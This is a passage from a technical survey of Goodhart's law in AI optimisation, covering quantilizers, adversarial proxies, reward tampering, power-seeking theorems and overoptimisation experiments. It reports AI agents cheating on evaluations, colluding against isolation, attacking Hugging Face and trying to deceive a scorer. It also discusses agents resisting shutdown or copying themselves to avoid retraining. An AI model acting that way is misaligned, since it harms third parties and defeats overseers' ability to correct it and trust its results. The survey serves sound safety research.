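Best-of-n sampling has a guarantee much like the quantilizer's. The average harm from the chosen answer is at most n times the average for a single answer from the base model, however the reward model scores the answers, because the chosen answer can't do more harm than all n combined. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, this bound means that the best of 100 is dangerous at most 10% of the time. The exact maximum in this example is 9.5%, the chance that at least one of the 100 answers is dangerous.

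At the same limit on w, a quantilizer scores slightly higher on the proxy than best-of-n does, on average. With normally distributed scores, the best of 100 answers averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.67 for a random choice from the top 1%. Best-of-n is easier to carry out, though, because it doesn't require working out where the top 1% begins.

The upper limit of n on w holds whether or not scores tie, but the usual KL formula for best-of-n, ln n − (n − 1)/n, is exact only if scores vary continuously, with no ties. For example, a model that always gives the same answer will still give it when the best of 1,000 samples is chosen, so the KL divergence is zero, but the formula gives 5.9 nats.

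### Where the trust comes from

The 1/α bound holds even if the proxy is wrong, but it is useful only if someone knows that actions drawn from the base distribution do little harm on average. This is hard to establish for rare disasters. To guarantee at most one disaster in 1,000 after choosing from the top 1%, the base rate must be no higher than one in 100,000. Establishing that with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 independent samples without a single disaster. Developers can't collect this evidence by trying the actions out if even one disaster would be too many.

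The bound also applies to whatever the quantilizer chooses between. If it chooses whole plans from the top half, no plan becomes more than twice as likely. If it chooses each of 20 successive actions from the top half, a particular sequence can become 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely. Small changes to individual actions can add up, as they do under an action-level KL penalty.

The limit on harm also applies to benefits. If sampling from the trusted distribution produces a cure for some disease once in a million tries, sampling from the top 1% produces it at most once in 10,000 tries, even with a perfect proxy. A quantilizer can reliably do somewhat better than the people it imitates. But to find something they would almost never think of, it needs a small α, which also weakens the protection against disasters.

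Developers could try to get around this by training a new model on the selected outputs, treating it as the trusted distribution and selecting again. Each round then satisfies the bound relative to the previous model, but the factors multiply. After three rounds of keeping the top 10%, an output can be 1,000 times as likely as it was under the original distribution. To keep the guarantee at 1/α, developers would have to re-measure the average cost after every round or count all the rounds against one overall limit.

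## What has been proved about an optimiser that acts against its overseers?

The theorems so far take the options and their errors as given. That is a poor model if the options come from someone who knows how the overseers will choose and has a different goal from theirs. In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with a different goal changes the relation between the proxy and the overseers' goal because the overseers are using the proxy.

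Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways an agent can act against its overseers. In a cobra effect, the overseers reward the agent for raising the proxy, and the agent raises it in a way they hadn't considered. In adversarial misalignment, the overseers offer no reward, but the agent knows what they will select for and makes its own selection first.

Suppose there are four proposals, one for each combination of quality G (1 or −1) and polish X (2 or −2). The overseers see only the sum M = G + X, and the agent wants them to pick a bad one.

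| Quality (G) | Polish (X) | Proxy (M) | Does the agent submit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | No |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | Yes |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | No |

Overseers who see all four proposals pick the first and get a quality of 1. If the agent submits only the middle two, the overseers pick the polished bad one and get −1, which is below the baseline of 0, even though the agent hasn't altered any scores. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of this behaviour, the agent favours options for which its own goal multiplied by the error is high.

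In the full pool, the error is independent of quality, so optimising the proxy there could not have lowered the average goal below baseline. The agent's filtering removed that independence. Majka and El-Mhamdi allow dependence, but they say they considered no malicious or adversarial player. Gao and colleagues didn't expect their 2022 experiments to capture adversarial Goodhart either, because their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy. They warned that their scaling laws might break down for models that were.

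### Gaming a published rule

The most developed mathematics is about people who adjust to a rule that judges them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game. First the Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people according to their features. Then each person, the Contestant, may change those features at a cost. The Jury wants its decisions to match what people deserved on their original features. Acceptance is worth 1 to the Contestant and rejection −1, so a Contestant facing rejection will change their features if they can gain acceptance at a cost below 2.

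Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that selects children by the number of books at home, which predicts success at school. Parents who know this can buy books that nobody reads. Suppose the school wants to admit children from homes with at least 50 books, admission is worth 2 to a family, and each extra book costs 0.05. A family will then buy up to 39 books, since 40 would cost 2. If the school publishes a cut-off of 50, every family with at least 11 books gets in. If it publishes 89, only families that started with at least 50 books can reach the cut-off, so the school admits exactly the children it wanted. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) has a similar example, in which the true cut-off is 50 and publishing 52 restores perfect accuracy.

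The general result covers separable costs, where changing features from x to y costs c₂(y) − c₁(x), or nothing if that is negative. Hardt and colleagues prove that, under such costs, the Jury can do as well with a cut-off on c₂ as with any other rule. With enough labelled examples, their algorithm finds a cut-off whose accuracy against gaming is arbitrarily close to the best possible.

Even the best possible rule may work badly. Suppose half the families can't afford any extra books and the school can't tell which. Every cut-off then makes mistakes. A cut-off of 89 rejects poor families who have between 50 and 88 books, while a cut-off of 50 admits richer families who started with as few as 11.

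Unless the costs have some structure, even finding a good rule can be intractable. Hardt and colleagues prove that getting very close to the best accuracy is NP-hard, so a fast method that worked in every case would also solve a large class of problems for which no fast method is known. This holds even if the Jury knows the whole population and how each person should be classified. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding a rule that is only locally optimal can also be computationally hard.

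Charles Goodhart later co-wrote *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), which studies this problem for numerical predictions instead of yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a lender predicts how well applicants will repay by multiplying a reported feature by a slope β and adding a constant. Inflating the feature by an amount a raises the prediction by βa and costs the applicant (c/2) × a², so the applicant's best choice is a = β/c, and every prediction is too high by β²/c. With β = 2 and c = 4, every applicant inflates the feature by 0.5 and every prediction is too high by 1.

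The lender can correct this by lowering the constant by 1. Applicants still have to inflate the feature, because an honest one would now get a prediction that is too low, so each bears a cost of 0.5 and gains no advantage. If the cost depends on the percentage by which applicants inflate the feature, the lender has to lower the slope instead, from 2 to about 1.46 in the corresponding example.

Statisticians often limit optimisation by penalising large slopes, to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. Hennessy and Goodhart show that such a penalty also reduces the error from manipulation, which grows with the square of the slope. But adjusting the constant term removes that error without any extra penalty. In their model, the reason to penalise slopes more than the lender would choose is to save applicants from wasted effort.

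These corrections rely on knowing the cost of manipulation. If c is really 2, applicants inflate by 1, the predictions are too high by 2, and lowering the constant by 1 removes only half the error. Overseers of an AI system seldom know how hard it is for the system to mislead them, and it may become easier as the system becomes more capable.

The models also usually assume that people know the rule exactly. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies what happens when they have to estimate it from data. Keeping a rule secret may make gaming harder, but Hardt and colleagues warn that rules can leak and that outsiders can often infer them from decisions.

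### Agents that report their own confidence

*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the oversight of AI agents. An agent knows the probability p that an action it wants to take will succeed, and it reports a probability r. Overseers use r to decide whether to approve the action, and they also score the report's accuracy. If the agent cared only about its score, it would do best to report p, but it also values approval.

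Suppose the overseers want to approve actions with at least a 60% chance of success. An agent that believes an action will succeed with probability p but reports r receives an average penalty of (p − r)², and approval is worth 0.09 to it. If the overseers approve reports of 0.6 or more, an agent with p = 0.5 will exaggerate, because the penalty is only 0.01. If they require 0.9, the penalty rises to 0.16, so the same agent reports honestly. An agent with p = 0.7 still exaggerates, because its penalty is only 0.04, and gets approval. With a cut-off of 0.9, the overseers therefore approve the right actions, although a report of 0.9 can come from an agent whose real confidence is anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9.

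Lovén and Tarkoma prove that this works for every scoring rule that, on its own, makes honesty strictly best, provided that approval isn't worth too much to the agent. They also prove that the overseers' best approval rule always gives some agents a reason to exaggerate. The overseers can therefore make good decisions without honest reports, but they need to know how much the agent values approval. If approval is worth 0.25, even a cut-off of 1 lets through agents with only slightly more than a 50% chance of success.

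The agent in this model can misreport, but it can't alter the score.

### When the reward signal may be false

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, do not assume that protection. In their model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward that the agent observes. In one of their examples, a household robot gets the maximum observed reward in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor. The model also covers agents that deliberately take over the reward channel.

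Their performance measure is regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knows which world it is in. Theorem 11 shows that if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. This is a no-free-lunch theorem, meaning that no method does well in every possible world.

Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. In one possible world these are the true rewards, and in another the true rewards are swapped. A robot that spends 70% of its time in the shower loses an average of 0.3 per step in the first world and 0.7 in the second. However the robot divides its time, the larger of the two losses is at least 0.5, and under the worst policy it is 1. The general proof pairs every world with one that produces the same observations but reverses the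 true rewards, so a policy that earns more true reward in one earns less in the other.

Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising, since allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between the rewards the agent observes and the true rewards. They then assume that only a limited number of states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that many states have high true rewards. These assumptions should make the task easier.

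Theorem 16 shows that two kinds of Bayesian agent can fail almost completely. One maximises observed reward, while the other uses it only as evidence about true reward. With ten possibly corrupt states, either agent can settle in a state worth 0.1 when another is worth 1. Corruption in two states is enough, because a bad state can look good and the best state can look bad. Trying to infer the true reward therefore does not guarantee safety, although the theorem describes the worst case, not the average one.

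One remedy is to optimise less, for example with a quantilizer, which chooses at random among states that appear to have high rewards. If there are 100 such states and at most two are corrupt, it has at most a 2% chance of picking a corrupt one.

The other remedy is to give the agent better information. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so it never observes anything that conflicts with a corrupt state's inflated reward. Suppose instead that the agent can learn about each state from other states, such as by hearing a human evaluation of the shower while standing in the kitchen. By Theorem 19, the agent can then learn the true rewards if it can observe each state either from one known safe state or from more than 2q states, where at most q are corrupt. With q = 2, five observations are enough because at least three must be right.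 Once the agent knows the true rewards, it can optimise them fully, and by Theorem 20 its average regret tends to zero.

This second remedy assumes that whether information is false depends on where the agent is, not on what the information is about. That may hold for a sensor fault, but it doesn't hold when an evaluator misjudges the same situation every time or when the agent can tamper with most of its sources.

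### Intervening in how reward arrives

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would have a reason to tamper with how its reward is provided. In their main example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 rating how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent could conclude that its reward is the number on the box or whatever number the camera reads. Both hypotheses fit all its past experience.

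The agent can test the hypotheses by putting a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If its reward is then 1 whatever the box displays, the second hypothesis is right. Suppose the agent gives that hypothesis a 10% chance, usually gets 0.6 per step and expects to run for another 1,000 steps. The agent loses at most one step's reward by running the test. If the second hypothesis is right, it can gain an extra 0.4 on each later step, so the expected gain is about 40.

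The argument has six assumptions, in paraphrase:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about its environment.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the costs and benefits of learning.
3. It has no strong built-in preference for the hypothesis its designers intended.
4. Testing the two hypotheses costs little under either of them.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out some achievement, an agent with a wide enough choice of actions can probably manage it.
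6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat less capable opponents in a game that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions lead to the experiment with the piece of paper. The last two lead Cohen and colleagues to expect a catastrophe. An agent that has secured a reward of 1 can still reduce the chance that someone removes the paper, and people who need the same resources or want to switch the agent off are in its way.

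This is an argument from plausible premises, not a theorem. The third assumption is open to doubt because nobody knows which hypotheses a trained network would favour. The argument also requires an agent that plans over a long period to increase its future reward. A network trained with reward would not necessarily do that, just as people do not necessarily aim at what evolution selected for. The better information that Everitt and colleagues describe doesn't straightforwardly solve the problem, because every new source of information about the goal reaches the agent through a physical channel that it could interfere with.

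### Do most goals favour keeping options open?

Cohen and colleagues' agent protects its reward because its goal concerns the reward itself. Other authors argue that almost any goal would give an agent similar reasons to act against its overseers. Maier and colleagues cite two formal papers for this claim, which links a bad proxy to loss of control.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models the world as regions that contain resources. An agent values what happens in some regions and is indifferent to others. If it can extract more resources from a region it is indifferent to than the extraction uses up, and the surplus would help it elsewhere, its best plan interferes with that region. Suppose an agent cares only about a factory, and a nearby forest contains five units of fuel that take one unit to extract. If the factory can use four more units,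 the agent takes the fuel whatever this does to the forest. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the harm comes from shared resources and a goal that leaves something out.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) defines the power of a state roughly as the best return an agent can achieve from that state, averaged over many possible reward functions. It doesn't model resources explicitly.

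Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which is one final state, or carry on and choose among three others. If the reward of each final state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average reward is 1/2 for shutdown and 3/4 for the best of the other three, so carrying on gives the agent more power. Shutdown has the highest reward of the four only a quarter of the time, so carrying on is the best policy for three quarters of reward functions.

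The theorems don't depend on rewards being evenly spread. Take a reward function that gives 1 for shutdown and 0 for everything else. Moving the 1 to each of the final states in turn produces four versions, and carrying on is optimal in three of them. Turner and colleagues prove that in environments with suitable symmetries, at least as many versions of any reward function favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. The symmetry needed here is that swapping shutdown with one of the other final states leaves the structure of the choice unchanged. For agents that maximise their long-run average reward, only the states where they can stay forever matter. If agents discount future rewards, the paths to those states must match too.

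The result applies to optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments. It doesn't show that training finds such policies, and Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal. The claim about "most reward functions" also need not hold for most of those that developers would choose. For example, if developers choose the version that rewards shutdown, the optimal policy shuts down.

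### Objections to the power-seeking theorems

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad raises five challenges to using the leading power-seeking theorems as grounds for expecting AI systems to disempower humanity. The four-state example helps show how large the gap is between the theorems and that conclusion.

Turner and colleagues define power as a wide choice of outcomes, and their definition doesn't involve other people. An agent that chooses a corridor with three doors over a corridor with one is seeking power in this sense, but it takes nothing from anyone. To conclude that people would lose control, one would also have to show that the agent gains options at their expense and can overcome their resistance.

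The theorem also doesn't measure how strong the incentive is. Suppose avoiding shutdown reduces the agent's reward by 0.3, perhaps because it has to deceive its operators. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown falls from 75% to about 45%. Even without this penalty, the share depends on how the modeller describes the outcomes. If the model has three final states in which the agent is off, for example in three different places, the share falls to half because there are three options on each side.

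The most important objection is that developers don't draw a reward function at random, and a trained system may not maximise any reward function. Counting reward functions therefore can't give the probability that a real system will resist shutdown.

Two papers that appeared before Thorstad's partly answer this. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extend the counting argument to procedures that aren't optimal. The argument then depends on whether changing some parameter, such as the goal, can redirect the procedure towards different outcomes. Krakovna and Kramár (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that an agent learns one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training, and then has to choose, in a new situation, whether to shut down. Under their simplifying assumptions,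 the agent probably avoids shutdown.

The second paper explains why a sensible training reward may not be enough, since many goals agree with it during training but differ from it elsewhere. But the probability that the system resists correction depends on how training chooses among those goals. If training favours goals under which the system accepts correction, the conclusion fails. The theorems don't show whether training does this, because they don't model how networks learn.

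In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the separate claim that a rational agent will protect its goals from change. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. An agent that abandons a goal doesn't break this requirement, because it then no longer has the goal. Someone who is saving for a boat and stops wanting one makes no mistake if they stop saving. To call the change itself irrational, one would need a view about which goals are worth having. People who argue that all kinds of goals lead to the same behaviour can't easily rely on such a view, because their argument is about means.

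The objection is less convincing when someone else is about to change the system's goal. Suppose developers plan to retrain a system tomorrow so that producing nails is no longer its goal, and it could prevent this today by copying itself elsewhere. Its goal today is still to have as many nails as possible produced next year, and copying itself would serve that goal. Southan and colleagues could answer that the system would be equally rational if it dropped the goal today. But Turner and colleagues' theorem describes programs that rank plans by a fixed reward function, and such a program cannot drop its goal. Their result about shutdown also doesn't require the agent to protect its goal from change, because the goal stays the same throughout.

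## What do measurements on trained models show?

To see how optimising a proxy affects the goal, researchers have to measure both. Human judgements are too expensive to collect for every answer in a large experiment, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as the goal. For proxies, they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers the gold model would prefer. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

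### A gold score that rises and falls

As optimisation increased, the gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell. This happened with both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and let the base policy's average gold score be zero. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold score well:

d × (a − b × d) for best-of-n sampling

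d × (a − b × ln d) for reinforcement learning

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Gao's team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails close to the base policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.2, the formula gives a gold-score gain of 0.90 for the best of 10 answers per question. The gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers, is still 1.16 with 60,000, and would disappear only at about 200 billion. Best-of-n sampling can therefore go far past the peak before it loses much of the gain.

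Larger proxies had a smaller b. In the best-of-n formula, halving b while a stays the same doubles both the height of the peak and its distance d from the base policy. More data also helped beyond about 2,000 comparisons, below which proxies did little better than chance. Training on four times as much data brought an improvement, but going through the same data four times did not.

Gao and colleagues found little sign that a larger language model exploits a proxy's flaws sooner. The gold scores of their models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both. Both models are small by current standards, so the comparison is weak evidence about much more capable ones. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, although this result may depend on the training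 settings.

The peak shows that optimising each of these proxies too far made results worse, but it doesn't show why. Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed noise can't produce a peak if the goal is normally distributed too. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. However, a peak would also appear if the errors were independent and heavy-tailed, if they were light-tailed but varied more for bad answers, or if the proxy omitted something valuable.

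A fall below baseline would be more informative, because best-of-n sampling can't cause one if the errors are independent of the goal. Both fitted formulas eventually fall below baseline and keep falling without limit, but that part is extrapolation. It can't hold indefinitely, because a finite set of possible texts has a lowest gold score.

The gold model is also a stand-in for people. Gao and colleagues note that their experiments leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want. They add that reward models tend to resemble one another, so results with a gold model might not apply to human judgement.

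### How much optimisation can the data support?

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods when GPT-4's judgements stood in for the goal, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

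Gao's team found no simple formula for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. They then trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and tested them on 128 new prompts, using each proxy to choose the best of n answers, with n up to 8,192. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score across the values of n they tried.

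This highest score rose almost linearly with √(ln D), where D is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, with noise-free labels, a linear fit to √(ln D) accounted for 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a linear fit to D. A linear fit to ln D accounted for 99.0%, too close to tell the two logarithmic fits apart for this proxy. Under either one, each further gain of the same size takes far more data than the last.

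Aouad and colleagues derive their formula from a simple model in which the gold scores of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each answer has a probability p of being relevant to a given prompt. They prove that no method can raise the average gold score by more than

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pD))),

where K is the limit on KL divergence in nats. The limit from K is the same one that applies to any normally distributed goal. The limit from D arises because the data say nothing about answers that nobody compared, so a method can't expect those to be better than average. D comparisons involve at most 2D answers, of which about 2pD are relevant to the prompt. If that number is 2,000, the largest possible gain is 3.9 standard deviations. If it is 2 million, the largest possible gain is 5.4.

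Aouad and colleagues recommend that K grow in line with ln(pD) because a larger K risks over-optimisation, but their theorem doesn't establish that risk. The proxy in their proof is the expected gold score given the data, so it already includes the Bayesian correction for the optimiser's curse. With such a proxy, increasing K never lowers the average gold score, though the gains level off. The theorem therefore explains why the score should plateau, but any fall has to come from differences between a trained proxy and this ideal one.

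### How heavy are the tails?

If errors are independent of the goal, the outcome of strong optimisation depends on whether the errors have heavy tails. Measuring the errors directly would require knowing the goal, so Kwa and colleagues examined the scores from two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha.

They began with 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random word-pieces. The smaller model's scores were roughly normal. Starling's were ambiguous, because one outlier suggested a heavy tail but the Hill estimator was consistent with a light one. The Hill estimator uses the largest values in a sample to estimate how slowly a power-law tail falls. If the tail is a power law, the estimate should settle at a steady value as the number of values used changes. (One sentence in the paper names Llama 7B-chat as the second scorer, but the results and figure captions name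 Starling.)

Random word-pieces are gibberish, so Kwa's team also used Llama 7B-chat to generate 16,000 sequences of up to 133 word-pieces, which Starling scored. The scores were approximately normal, and the Hill estimate did not settle on a value. The team gives this result more weight because a language model is a more realistic base policy than a random generator.

Sampling rarely reaches the most extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for text that Starling would score very highly. The best text they found scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for the base model, but the natural logarithm of its probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would use about 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only 0.019. Keeping only the highest-scoring one in 630,000 of Llama's ordinary answers would use the same KL divergence and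 raise the average far more. The search found nothing like the huge gains for little KL divergence that heavy tails make possible, but it can't rule them out, because a better search might find higher scores.

The samples can also miss rare errors. An error that occurs once in 100,000 answers will probably not appear in a sample of 16,000, but it would appear about ten times in a training run that generates a million answers.

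A light-tailed score is also only indirect evidence about the error. If the error is independent of the goal, a heavy tail in the error must show up in the score, because at least half of all answers have a goal value at or above the median, and so at least half of all huge errors produce huge scores. But if the error depends on the goal, the two can cancel out. Suppose the scores follow the standard bell curve and the goal equals the score, except that half of the answers scoring above 3 are manipulative. A manipulative answer's goal value is minus the damage it does, and the damage exceeds x with probability (10/x)² for x above 10. The error then has a power-law tail, and the average goal value is −8.4 among answers scoring above 3, compared with about −0.02 overall. No test of the scores alone could detect this, because they still follow an exact bell curve.

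Kwa and colleagues say that such cancellation is possible but don't expect it in practice. Their measurements are evidence against one cause of failure, independent errors with heavy tails, in two old reward models.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) notes that widely used open-source reward models often appear roughly light-tailed on prompts similar to their training data, so its experiments on heavy tails had to add them artificially. Reward models should be most reliable on familiar prompts, so this observation is weak evidence about how they behave on the unfamiliar text that strong optimisation can produce.

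*Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses the Hill estimator to estimate a tail index for each prompt, but its scores lie between 0 and 1. The index measures how concentrated the scores are near the maximum. If the fitted curve still holds 0.1 below the maximum, about 10% of answers score within 0.1 of the maximum when the index is 1, and about 32% when it is 2. A high index therefore means that near-perfect scores are common, which is a different property from the heavy tails in the theorems.

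### Experiments with answers that can be checked

For tasks that call for a computer program, researchers can measure the goal by running the program. In the preprint *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (September 2026), Reddy M and Karmakar set tasks based on short hidden programs built from six operations on whole numbers, such as doubling and negating. A candidate program's gold score is the share of eight test cases in which it gives the right output.

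The proxy is a learned verifier, a model that scores a program without running it. Reddy M and Karmakar deliberately made it shallow, so it uses only the program's length and how often each operation and each adjacent pair of operations occurs. They fitted it to 1,000 random programs per task and averaged the results over 60 tasks. They then repeated the experiment with ten operations, about 10 billion possible programs and 120 tasks, and added a stronger verifier with 359 features.

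| Tasks and method of selection | Gold score of a random candidate | Highest gold score | Gold score at the largest n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six operations, running the programs | 0.079 | Still rising | 0.831 (n = 2,048) |
| Six operations, shallow verifier | 0.079 | Near n = 512 | 0.104 (n = 2,048) |
| Ten operations, shallow verifier | 0.056 | 0.191 (n = 256) | 0.184 (n = 4,096) |
| Ten operations, stronger verifier | 0.056 | Still rising | 0.357 (n = 4,096) |

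In the six-operation tasks, selection with the shallow verifier passed a breaking point, but the result at n = 2,048 was still slightly better than a random choice. In the larger experiment, Reddy M and Karmakar had predicted that the shallow verifier's results would collapse. The results levelled off instead, and the small decline from the peak could have been due to chance. The stronger verifier showed no breaking point up to n = 4,096. Results were also mixed in Karwowski and colleagues' small artificial environments, where performance fell in only about a fifth of experiments.

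The experiments also support the earlier conclusion that a proxy's overall correlation with the goal is a poor predictor of how well selecting by the proxy works. If proxy and goal are jointly normal with correlation ρ, selecting by the proxy achieves a fraction ρ of the gain from selecting by the goal itself. In the ten-operation tasks, the shallow verifier had a correlation of about 0.50, but selecting by it achieved only 0.32 of the gold score achieved by running the programs. Language models that judged code without running it had a correlation of about 0.12, yet they achieved 0.74 of the best possible score when choosing among 32 programs.

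For the weaker of two such judges, Claude Haiku 4.5, this fraction fell from 0.835 with two candidates to 0.729 with 32. For the stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the decline was smaller and could be due to chance. The fraction can fall even if the chosen programs don't get worse, because the best available program also improves as the number of candidates grows. These results show that selection by the judge loses some of the benefit of a wider search, but they don't show that adding candidates eventually makes the chosen programs worse.

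Reddy M and Karmakar also used reinforcement learning to train a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to write code. With a fixed proxy, the proxy score rose from 0.44 to 0.62. The gold score, which came from running the code, rose to 0.617 and then fell to 0.063 as the model's answers became very short and useless. When they refitted the proxy every 25 steps, using test results from a tenth of the recent answers, the final gold score was 0.397. When they used labels from a language model instead of test results, it was 0.288.

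This supports Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proposal to keep updating the proxy, but it comes from one run per method. Even when the researchers trained the model on the gold score itself, that score fell from a peak of 0.687 to 0.460. That run had no proxy error, so unstable training or a lucky peak must explain the fall. The same causes may explain part of the much larger fall with the fixed proxy.

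Gao and colleagues had already used their formula to estimate the benefit of updating the proxy. The estimate assumes that developers train a fresh proxy k times, that each proxy is as good as the first, and that the distances d add up from round to round. The peak is then k times as high and k times as far from the base policy. Gao and colleagues expect the estimate to fail when k is large.

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on legal questions, with a reward that counted citations, legal jargon and words. Accuracy on 320 yes-or-no questions fell from a baseline of 50% to 7.2%, mainly because the model stopped giving an answer. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 10.9%. Responses were limited to 256 word-pieces, but the reward favoured longer ones, so the model filled the space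 and the final line, which held the answer, was cut off.

The mechanism closely resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, since space is a shared budget and the proxy omits the answer. The size of the loss depends on how one defines the goal. If a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0, the average falls only from about 0.10 to 0.03. The proxy was unrelated to correctness, so the experiment can't show how a reasonably good proxy fails.

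### AI systems that exploit their scorers

In 2022, Gao and colleagues assumed that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy. That assumption no longer holds for the most capable systems. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its attempt to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. The time horizon estimate depends heavily on how METR counts these attempts.

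| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. It adds that prompts and task wording can also influence how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

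The results show a large gap between the raw score and the ability it is meant to measure. They can't show a heavy tail, because a task that a model either passes or fails can add at most one point of error. It matters instead which attempts receive the undeserved points. The results also can't show a breaking point, because METR tested a finished model and didn't vary how strongly it was optimised. Less cheating in a future model would be hard to interpret too, because, as METR warns, a model with far fewer visible problems might have learned to evade detection.

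A more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

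Many of the agents were given tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. An agent that works honestly always fails such a task, so every pass is an error in the proxy. The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, so they looked for ways to deceive it. METR cautions that its data missed a small part of the activity and that its investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

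The test score did not account for the interests of the company that was harmed. The incident is closer to the models of adversarial agents and corrupted rewards than to selection from a fixed pool, because the agents acted on the world and tried to change how the scorer would judge them. It shows that capable agents will sometimes go to great lengths to exploit a scorer, but not whether agents trained with less optimisation would have behaved differently.

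## Do the theorems justify a limit on general-purpose AI?

Maier and colleagues expect AI systems to exploit the flaws in their objectives more effectively as developers optimise them harder, until people can no longer control them. Their paper makes the most direct case for basing a limit on the theorems, and it seems to have had no published reply so far. At its strongest, the argument has six premises:

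1. Training never produces a model that meets its objective exactly.
2. The objective never captures exactly what developers want.
3. Under strong optimisation, some kinds of discrepancy between proxy and goal become harmful, and the tail of the discrepancy determines which.
4. Training a general-purpose AI system is strong optimisation in the sense that the theorems require.
5. Nobody can tell in advance whether a system's discrepancy is the harmful kind, or where its breaking point lies.
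6. Beyond that point, a sufficiently capable system would resist correction, and people would lose control of it for good.

The conclusion is that developers need to limit optimisation.

### Training that falls short of its objective

A model's loss measures how badly it does, and training tries to lower it. Maier and colleagues take the difference between a trained model's real-world loss and the lowest loss any model could achieve, and split it into three parts. The split comes from Bottou and Bousquet (2007), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*:

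- Approximation error is how much worse the best model of the chosen size and type is than the best possible model.
- Estimation error is how much worse the model with the lowest training loss is than the best model of that size and type.
- Optimisation error is how much worse the model that training actually produces is than the one with the lowest training loss.

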